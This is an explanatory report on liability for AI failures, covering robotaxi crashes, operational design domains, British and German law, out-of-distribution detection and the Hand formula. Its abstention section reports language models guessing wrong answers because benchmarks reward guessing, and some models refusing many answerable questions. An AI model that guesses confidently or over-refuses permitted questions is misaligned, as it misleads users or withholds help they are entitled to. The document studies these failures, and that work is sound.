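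California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 cars. Two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks prompted NHTSA to investigate how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

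Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and run a safety compliance program under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The government can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement. Resolving the charge didn't require deciding whether Cruise should have foreseen the crash. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

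### San Antonio: a flood the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo acknowledges in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through. The car slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

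The software was apparently built to slow down for standing water on faster roads without necessarily stopping. That would make sense for puddles, since a car that stops for every puddle blocks traffic and may get hit from behind. SFist suggests that Waymo was overcorrecting for earlier cars that had stopped in traffic for small puddles, but this is a guess, and Waymo's recall report gives no cause.

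Waymo could not plausibly call a flood unforeseeable. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on the day of the incident. Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* reports that it was the second incident involving floods and Waymo's San Antonio cars within a month. If the earlier car had also driven into deep water, Waymo had specific notice of the fault, though its own chronology begins on April 20.

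That same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if fast roads might flood, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had the new restrictions. Waymo was still developing a permanent software remedy when it filed its report in May. The speed of the interim fix suggests that Waymo could have taken such a precaution earlier, although it meant turning away some passengers in bad weather.

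NHTSA had opened an investigation, but a recall doesn't establish whether a company was negligent. No passenger or pedestrian had an injury to sue over, so a court had little opportunity to consider that question.

### Which of these was an OOD failure?

An unusual accident is an OOD failure only if unfamiliar input caused the model's error. Waymo's case doesn't appear to qualify, because the car recognized the danger but responded wrongly. A car could make the same mistake in a flood just like those in its training data.

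Uber's case may include an OOD failure. The classification may have kept changing because few of Uber's training examples showed people pushing bicycles across a road, but establishing this would require Uber's training records. The car could have avoided Herzberg without classifying her correctly if the software had kept her earlier positions and detected that something was moving into its lane. The engineers chose to discard those positions, so this part of the failure came from a design rule and would have remained even if the images had been familiar.

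The Cruise crash comes closest to being an out-of-distribution failure. Training data would rarely include a person lying against the front of the car after another vehicle had thrown her there, and the software failed to recognize her legs even though a camera showed them. But the lidar was blocked and gave the software less information, which is a different problem from unfamiliarity. Having the car move again almost immediately was also a design choice.

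A company can easily claim after a crash that the situation was new, because any scene is unique if it is described in enough detail. For example, no other Waymo car had encountered that water on that road at that moment. The claim is also hard for outsiders to check, since the company usually holds the training data. Whether an input is out of distribution (OOD) depends partly on what data the developer collected. If a company never recorded anyone crossing away from a crosswalk, jaywalkers would be OOD for its cars, but the company would be no less responsible for hitting one.

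The designers needed to foresee only a general kind of situation to take the missing precaution. Uber needed to expect people to cross the road where there was no crosswalk. Waymo needed to expect some floods to be too deep to drive through. Cruise needed to expect that a person might be under a car after a collision, without imagining how she got there. Planning for general situations matters most where risk has a heavy tail, because no company can list every rare chain of events, but one precaution can protect against many of them.

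### Why courts have said little about foreseeability

Uber and Cruise both settled, so neither had to defend its foresight before a civil jury. A robotaxi company has good reasons to settle. It usually owns and operates the car as well as developing the software, and it has detailed crash recordings that the injured person's lawyers will want to see. Settling keeps those recordings out of a public trial and avoids a precedent. Passengers may also have agreed in an app's terms of service to take disputes to private arbitration, which rarely produces a public ruling.

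Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages arising from the accident, as the NTSB explains in its Tempe report. Herzberg's family therefore could not have shown a jury the board's conclusion that Uber should have anticipated people crossing away from crosswalks. They would have had to prove this with their own experts and Uber's records.

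Some lawsuits also concern familiar dangers. In 2025, a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo after a passenger opened a robotaxi's door into her path. Because city cyclists know this danger well, a court is more likely to have to decide whether Waymo took adequate precautions and how much of the blame belongs to the passenger than whether the harm was foreseeable. A case like Cruise's would test the general-type-of-harm rule much better, but companies have the most reason to settle such cases.

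### Comparisons with human drivers

Robotaxi companies often answer criticism of individual crashes by citing their overall record. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's data from 170 million fully autonomous miles show its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If this means one-thirteenth as many such crashes per mile, the reduction is about 92 percent.

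Waymo collected these data itself. The result may still be right, but a fair comparison must use human drivers on similar roads and in similar weather, and must count crashes in the same way for both. People often fail to report minor collisions, for example, while a robotaxi records its own. A company that keeps its cars off flooded roads would also need to exclude human crashes on such roads.

The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, so 170 million miles would fall well short even if no one had died.

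A good overall safety record can also hide a particular fault. Koopman recounts that Cruise's chief executive cited the company's overall record to justify keeping its cars on the road after the San Francisco crash. At the rate Cruise later estimated, the fault in its cars would contribute to between about 2 and 17 collisions with a risk of serious injury in 170 million miles. A fleet could have that fault and still have fewer crashes than human drivers.

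## Who is responsible when a system is used outside the conditions it was designed for?

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted when and where its robotaxis could drive. A developer who can't list every rare situation can often set similar limits by stating which conditions a system can handle and keeping it out of the rest. These limits also affect who is responsible for an accident. If Bob had sold his pedestrian detector for daytime use only, he might have been able to blame a night-time crash on the driver, depending on what he had told drivers and what the car could have done to enforce the limit.

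### What an operational design domain contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design a system for. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) explains that a domain can restrict the weather, area and time of day, or require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

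J3016 also defines the levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises, as with Autopilot. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its domain, and a Level 5 car would not be limited to a domain.

ISO (2023) provides a common vocabulary for writing a domain in its standard ISO 34503. It groups the conditions under three headings:

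- scenery, such as road types, lanes, junctions, surfaces and roadworks;
- environmental conditions, such as weather, dust, lighting and radio connections;
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

The developer can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only if some other condition holds. The boundaries should be objective. "No heavy rain" is a poor limit because engineers can disagree about what counts as heavy, while anyone with a gauge can check a limit in millimeters per hour. Some boundaries remain hard to define, and a report from the US Department of Transportation gives rain as an example because even drop size varies.

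ISO accepts that in practice no domain will cover everything a car may meet where customers use it, so the car needs a fallback for when it leaves the domain. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), either a person takes over driving or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as by stopping in a safe place.

The software can trigger the fallback only if it keeps comparing current conditions with the domain. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* lists evidence the software can use, including weather data, the quality of lane markings, sensor diagnostics and the certainty of the car's location estimate. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives an example of a fallback in which the car drives to a nearby roadside parking lot and waits for instructions. ISO 34503 doesn't cover the requirements for monitoring, so a well-written domain doesn't show that the car can detect when it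 has left the domain.

### A robotaxi in the rain

A short domain for an imaginary robotaxi might read:

- **Roads:** mapped city streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, but no tunnels or unmapped roadworks.
- **Light:** daylight, or darkness with working street lights.
- **Rain:** up to 7 mm an hour. Above 3.5 mm an hour, the car may not exceed 25 mph.
- **Water, snow and ice:** no standing water deeper than 5 cm, and no snow or ice.
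- **Connection:** a working link to remote staff.

A passenger orders a fifteen-minute trip at 6:00 p.m., when the rain gauge reads 2 mm an hour. The reading then rises by 0.5 every minute. The car may need four minutes to reach a safe parking place, during which the rate could rise by 2, and the gauge can read up to 1 too low. So the car must start looking for a place to stop when the reading reaches 7 − 2 − 1 = 4.

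| Time | Rain reading (mm an hour) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 2.0 | Accepts the trip |
| 6:01 | 2.5 | Slows to 25 mph, because the true rate may be 3.5 |
| 6:04 | 4.0 | Heads for a parking place |
| 6:08 | 6.0 | Has parked, just as the true rate may be reaching 7 |

The passenger waits for a human driver to collect her. The calculation assumes that rainfall never increases by more than 0.5 mm per hour each minute, and a cloudburst could exceed that rate. The developer can check the assumption against the city's weather records before the service opens.

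### Who let the car run there?

Suppose the car hits a cyclist at 6:02, well inside its domain, because a reflection in a puddle caused a software error. Nobody could have foreseen that reflection, but the maker had stated that the car could handle this much rain, so it can't use the weather as an excuse. By publishing the domain, the maker claimed to know how the car performs in this class of conditions. If the cyclist sued for negligence, she would still have to prove that the maker was careless, but she could begin by asking for the evidence behind that claim.

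Outside the domain, the maker can hardly call a failure unforeseeable, because it set the limit itself. Responsibility then depends on who let the car run there:

- If the rain gauge broke and the car carried on through a downpour, the maker is responsible, because the car should have detected the fault and stopped.
- If the company running the fleet raised the rain limit to carry more passengers, the operator is responsible.
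- If the owner of a private car disabled the gauge to keep the system running, the owner is responsible.

More than one party may be at fault. A maker that let operators change the system's rain limit without any check would share the blame with an operator that changed it.

SAE International's *J3016* (2018) assigns roles according to a driving system's design, not necessarily according to what people do. A driver who reads email while using a Level 2 system is still the driver under this standard, but that role doesn't determine who was at fault, and the system's maker may share the blame.

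### British law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the conditions a self-driving vehicle is designed for a legal limit. The government can authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances, which the authorization must state. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) gives the example of a car that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight. A company, called the "authorized self-driving entity", must take general responsibility for ensuring that each authorized vehicle continues to meet this standard. On journeys with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems.

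The Act calls a person who could take over driving a "user-in-charge" and gives her immunity from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. When the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand" that gives her time to prepare. If she hasn't taken over in that time, she loses her immunity for what follows. But the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, and if it doesn't, she keeps her immunity for any offence that results.

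She loses her immunity for using the system outside its authorized conditions only if she deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to make the system run there, or knew that somebody else had. If she presses the button on an unsuitable road and the system wrongly turns on, she remains immune under the wording of the Act. She is also protected if the government has suspended the authorization and she couldn't reasonably have known. The commentary suggests that a company might deactivate the feature remotely in such cases.

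This immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that insurers will pay injured people and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which is likely to include the self-driving entity or the operator. None of these provisions took effect when the Act became law in May 2024. As of September 2026, the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027, according to Carrilho.

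### German law

German law requires more of the person in the driver's seat. Under the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe before a 2026 amendment, someone who switches on a Level 3 system is still the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must take over immediately if the system prompts her or if she should recognize from obvious circumstances that the conditions for its intended use no longer hold. The system must alert her to any use that contradicts its description, but this provision doesn't require it to block such use.

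The two countries could therefore treat the same driver differently. Suppose thick fog, which is outside the system's domain, descends on a motorway, but the car fails to detect it and drives too fast. A British user-in-charge who was watching a film would keep her immunity, because the car had issued no transition demand. A German driver could be at fault, because anyone glancing up would have seen the fog. If the car had instead left its domain because 8 mm of rain was falling an hour rather than 7, the German driver would have a good defense, since few people could tell the difference.

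*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that Level 4 cars in Germany may drive only in areas that the authorities have approved. When a car reaches the edge of its area, or any other limit of the system, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A "technical supervisor" outside the car can switch it off or approve maneuvers, and is liable for negligently failing in these duties.

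An injured pedestrian can usually claim compensation without knowing whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The car's registered keeper is liable without fault for injuries it causes in operation, and a software error doesn't normally count as the kind of outside event that would excuse the keeper. The keeper must carry insurance, and the pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer. The design conditions matter more when the insurer tries to recover its payout from the manufacturer. The research service regards the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the main unresolved liability problem.

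The Level 3 rules may have few practical tests for now. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

### American practice and the safety board's recommendation

The United States has no national system for authorizing a car for use within a stated domain. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and states set many of the rules for driverless cars. Rules that California adopted in 2018 required a company to disclose its driverless cars' domain, and certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside it, before offering them to the public. Where no such rule applies, a court may have to decide after an accident whether the maker should have prevented the car from driving itself outside its domain.

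California's rules did not cover driver assistance systems. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB advised carmakers to restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply at the time, but later told the board that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them.

Tesla was right that a driver using Level 2 automation is supposed to handle whatever the car can't. But J3016 defines a domain for every level of driving automation, so Autopilot had one whether or not the car enforced it. Enforcement was feasible, since General Motors used maps to restrict Super Cruise to its domain. In its 2020 report on the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could be used as a contributing cause, and also blamed federal regulators for not developing a way to verify such safeguards. In a 2023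 recall, Tesla added checks on drivers who used Autopilot's steering away from controlled-access highways, but still allowed them to use it on those roads.

### Intended purpose in other kinds of AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses a similar idea for many other products. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in advertising as well as in instructions, so a company can't advertise a feature for city streets and then rely on a manual that limits it to motorways. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or interaction with other systems.

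Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Customers who deploy a system will have to follow its instructions. A customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk will take on the provider's duties. The Act is enforced mainly through fines, so an injured person would need to claim compensation under another law.

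Medical regulators approve software for specific uses, called "indications". In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The indication covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it named one model of camera. The software can reject a poor photograph, but the clinic has to select the right patients. American doctors may generally use an approved device for other purposes if they judge it appropriate, though its maker is not allowed to promote those uses. A doctor who uses a device this way takes on more of the responsibility, because she has the training to judge the risk and chose to accept it.

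Companies that sell language models rely on usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A rule like this restricts what people may use the model for, but doesn't specify which kinds of input it handles reliably. The model can't check whether a doctor will read its answer. If a company knows that many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms, a clause in the policy does little to show that the company guarded against bad advice. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to direct people to a doctor, would be better evidence.

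### Objections to relying on a stated domain

People define domains in human categories, such as rain and darkness, but a model's errors may depend on features that nobody listed, such as reflective strips. The scanner maker's inverted colors in the pneumonia study might have been another such feature. A domain therefore isn't proof of safety, since a car can satisfy every listed condition and still meet a scene it can't interpret. But the domain can still determine who is responsible. If the strips confuse a car that its maker approved for lit streets at night, the failure is inside the domain and the maker is responsible. Otherwise, a company could reduce its responsibility by thinking of fewer conditions. Developers can also add a troublesome feature to the domain once they know about it, just as the indication for IDx-DR specified the camera.

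A maker might instead write so many exclusions that almost any crash falls outside the domain, and then blame the user. Ordinary drivers can't measure rainfall or know which streets a company has mapped. A fair rule would hold users responsible for crossing a limit only if the car warned them in time or they could easily see that they had crossed it. British law comes close to requiring a warning, and German law accepts either condition. The rule is still hard on someone who has to take over suddenly after ten minutes of reading. According to the German research service's account of Level 3, drivers usually get a few seconds' notice, which may be too little to understand a complicated scene. Neither country's protections cover driver assistance.

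Stating a system's domain may not protect its maker from liability if people predictably use the system outside it. The *Benavides* jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a crash on a road that, according to the plaintiffs' experts, was outside Autopilot's domain. Stating limits is still useful to carmakers, even if courts hold them responsible anyway, because it helps them identify which misuse to guard against. ISO advises testing outside the domain for this reason. A warning may be enough if the maker can do nothing more. It is a weaker defense if the software could have refused to start, and a stronger one if the user bypassed a safeguard.

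But switching a system off is not always the safest choice. A robotaxi that can't see in the dark should stay parked, but Bob's detector only supports a human driver. Even if it misses a third of pedestrians at night, it may brake for the other two-thirds. If it causes few false alarms, switching it off after sunset would make the car more dangerous. Bob should leave it on, tell drivers how much worse it is in the dark, and stop advertising it as equally effective at all hours.

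## Is it negligent to deploy a model that cannot tell when an input is unfamiliar?

A robotaxi can park when its rain gauge passes a limit because its developer listed heavy rain in advance. To catch conditions that nobody listed, developers have looked for a warning that software can raise whenever an input differs from the training data. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, but that score is a poor guide to whether the input is unfamiliar. Better warnings exist, though they miss some unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms on ordinary ones. Whether it is careless to sell a model without one depends on how well the warning would work and how much harm or expense each false alarm would cause.

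### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

The network that tells cows from camels computes a raw score z for each label. It then converts the scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

confidence in label k = exp(zₖ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels j)

The formula always divides 100 percent between "cow" and "camel", even if a customer submits a photograph of a toaster. If the toaster's raw scores are 4 for cow and 1 for camel, the confidence in "cow" is 95 percent, which means only that "cow" fits better than "camel".

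In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network tends to be highly confident on strange inputs rather than split its confidence evenly. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores follow a linear formula. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing. Doubling the toaster's scores from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2 raises the confidence from 95 to 99.8 percent, and for almost any starting input the confidence approaches 100 percent as the multiplier grows.

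Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues found a similar problem with them. A network trained on the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95 percent on its own test images, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 82.5 percent on random noise. They then trained a network to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10 percent on noise and 26 percent on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. But it stayed at 76 percent on photographs from a different collection with 100 kinds of object, which look more like the training images.

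### Calibration and its decay

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one. The small network was well calibrated. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. One reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

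The researchers recommended temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. A constant of 2 would lower the toaster's 95 percent to 82 percent without changing the top-ranked label. The method assumes that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models on inputs that differed from their training data. They distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration both got worse, and temperature scaling on the original data did not prevent the loss of calibration. In a separate test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave highly confident answers to images that weren't digits.

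Calibration is measured as an average over all inputs, so it reveals little about rare ones. If 100 inputs in a million are unfamiliar and a model is certain but wrong about every one, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to its average calibration error.

### What the remedies assume

An **ensemble** consists of several networks trained separately, usually with different random seeds, whose confidences the developer averages. If the networks disagree about a strange input, the average confidence falls. Ensembles performed best overall in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The method depends on the networks disagreeing, but five networks trained on the same daytime images may share a shortcut and all make the same mistake. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

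An **OOD detector** calculates how typical an input looks, for example from the network's raw scores, and flags the input if the result passes a threshold. This works only if unfamiliar inputs score differently from familiar ones.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a developer has 999 labeled images that she did not use for training. She records the confidence the network gave to the correct label for each image and takes the 950th highest figure as a threshold. For a new image, she lists every label to which the network gives at least that much confidence. The list will include the correct label at least 95 percent of the time, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the 999. The 95 percent is an average over all inputs, so the guarantee could hold even if 100 inputs in a million were unfamiliar and the lists were wrong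 for all 100.

**Abstention** means withholding an answer when one of these warnings is strong enough. It requires a fallback, such as a doctor who can read the scan.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows why developers shouldn't expect a detector that works on every kind of unfamiliar input, though such a detector would avoid most of these assumptions. The paper calls detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the data increase. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

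Detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general if they overlap with familiar ones. For example, a dim shape could be a post, which the training data include, or an animal, which they don't. The model should treat the shape as a post if such animals are rare on the road, and raise an alarm if they are common. The training data contain no animals, so they can't show which policy is right.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In that case, Fang and colleagues prove that standard fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. They also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. An extended version, *On the Learnability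 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), finds similar limits when success is measured by AUC.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that these results are too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. It shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which allows the rate of progress to vary from case to case. But a developer relying on that definition might not know in advance how much data would be enough.

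### Why language models guess

A language model can express uncertainty by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing discourage this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers to the stage when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The paper derives a lower limit on errors that is closely related to the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give wrong answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions after this stage. The paper also lists out-of-distribution prompts as a cause of error. For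 example, a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, because training text more often contains other versions of the riddle.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance beats "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for that answer. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

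p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. Some benchmarks, such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), now score a wrong guess below an abstention. In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

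### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the models they were built from. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traces poor abstention in small models to reasoning training. An unanswerable question isn't necessarily unfamiliar, so these tests measure something related but not identical to OOD detection.

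Training can change this behavior. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave small models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value c for abstaining. Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with c as the confidence target. Standard reinforcement learning worked badly with this reward. In a maze task, the agent always chose the safe option whenever c was 0.3 or more. The researchers therefore changed the training objective to keep the incentive to solve the task from fading.

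On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73 percent of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

Other models decline questions they could have answered:

- *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models fine-tuned to abstain when the documents supplied with a question don't contain the answer. They abstained correctly about 89 percent of the time, but attempted only 43 to 44 percent of the answerable questions. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge.
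- In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained whenever it should have, but also on 36 percent of the questions it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B abstained correctly 94 percent of the time and needlessly only 4 percent of the time.
- *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, which it considers too many to be useful.

These results show that developers can reduce guessing, though the number of answers lost as a result varies widely. Most of the models are small or at least a year old, so the results don't show how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 guess.

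### The Hand formula

An injured person must show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. The best-known test for this comes from a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, while its only attendant was ashore, and sank with a cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

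B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. If a precaution prevents only some accidents, the expected-loss side of Hand's formula should count only the losses it would prevent.

Suppose a model receives a million inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 80 percent of those and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the rest will catch 80 unfamiliar inputs and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or about 625 per catch. The model would have handled many of the 80 correctly anyway, so suppose that one catch in 20 prevents a serious mistake, for a total of four.

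The table compares two uses of this detector, with invented costs. In the car, one unnecessary hard stop in 200 causes a rear-end crash that costs $30,000, so each unnecessary stop costs $150 on average.

| | X-ray software | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an alarm | A radiologist looks again | The car brakes hard |
| Cost of each false alarm | $10 | $150 |
| Total burden | $500,000 | $7.5 million |
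| Loss from each serious mistake | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Total loss prevented | $2 million | $4 million |

Under the Hand formula, it would be negligent to leave the detector out of the X-ray software but not out of the car, even though each mistake by the car does more damage.

Both results depend on the assumptions. If only one hard stop in 1,000 caused a crash, the burden in the car example would fall to $1.5 million, and the formula would favor the detector. But those figures leave out the effect on passengers and traffic. If the car assessed one scene per second, it would brake hard about every 20 seconds, and nobody could use it. Uber's engineers delayed hard braking in their test cars because they worried about false alarms. With the X-ray software, the radiologist may stop looking carefully after hundreds of false alarms. If her second looks prevent one mistake instead of four,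 the benefit only equals the cost.

The same detector can be worthwhile in a car if the response to an alarm is milder. If the car slows slightly and leaves more room ahead, at a cost of $1 per false alarm, the burden falls to $50,000, far less than the loss from a single serious crash. The detector is also more useful when unfamiliar inputs are common. If a hospital replaces some scanners and 10,000 scans in a million are unfamiliar, the detector catches 8,000 of them and raises about six false alarms for each one it catches.

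The formula is harder to apply before an accident than these sums suggest. A developer can measure the 5 percent false-alarm rate on ordinary data, but she can measure the 80 percent catch rate only on unfamiliar inputs she has collected. The work of Fang and colleagues gives her no reason to expect the same rate on other unfamiliar inputs. After an accident, experts can run the detector on the recorded input. If it raises no alarm, the injured person will struggle to prove that leaving the detector out caused the harm.

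### Does industry custom settle the matter?

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court rejected the kind of defense a developer might raise by pointing out that competitors sell similar models without detectors. Two tugs lost their barges, with cargoes of coal, in a gale off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have persuaded a careful captain to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

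Custom is still evidence of what is practical, and it can count against a developer whose competitors use a precaution. But the decision doesn't require companies to adopt every available device. A radio that receives weather reports is much easier to justify than a detector that raises 625 false alarms for each correct one.

The count by Kalai and colleagues suggests that rewarding guesses was customary for language models in 2025, so a company that did so could say it was doing what everyone did. That defense has weakened since researchers published alternative scoring rules and showed that training can greatly reduce wrong answers. A doctor who relies on such a model may be in a different position from its developer, because courts have traditionally given more weight to professional custom in judging medical care.

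### When a warning is a reasonable precaution

A light sensor could have detected that it was night with very few false alarms, so Bob didn't need an OOD detector for that. The car's software could then have warned the driver not to rely on automatic braking. When a condition is already known to be dangerous and a simple check can identify it, a developer has little excuse for leaving the check out.

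A general detector is meant for conditions nobody has listed, such as reflective strips before 2025. It is a reasonable precaution if it catches a useful share of realistic test cases and someone can respond to an alarm with little expense or disruption. A developer who tried a detector and rejected it because of false alarms has a good argument under the Hand formula, if she also considered milder responses than hard braking. A developer who never tried one would find it harder to show that the burden was too great.

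The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If a parent asks about a child's dose of medicine and the model declines to answer, the parent has to call a pharmacist, while a wrong answer could be fatal. A company that trained its model to guess at such questions would be hard to defend. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, so a company can reasonably let its model guess more often at those.

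Some systems must act within a second and have nobody to take over, and there may be no detector of unfamiliar inputs accurate enough for them. Selling such a system without a detector isn't negligent in itself, but the developer then has to control the risk in other ways, such as lower speeds, more sensors or a narrower operational design domain. If these aren't enough, the reasonable precaution is not to sell the system for that use.

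A developer should also avoid presenting a confidence score as more reliable than it is. Researchers have known since at least 2019 that calibration can fail when the data change. If medical software displays "99 percent" beside a diagnosis at a hospital where nobody has checked the calibration, the maker could easily remove the number.

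## Can a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the failure was undiscoverable?

The woman in reflective strips might well lose a negligence claim against Alice, who took reasonable care. If Alice had sold her cars in Europe, the woman could bring a product liability claim instead, and Alice's care would not be a defense. The woman would have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect injured her. Alice could then try the development-risks defense, which is the closest European product liability law comes to accepting "nobody could have known" as an excuse. It excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

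### A compromise over undiscoverable defects

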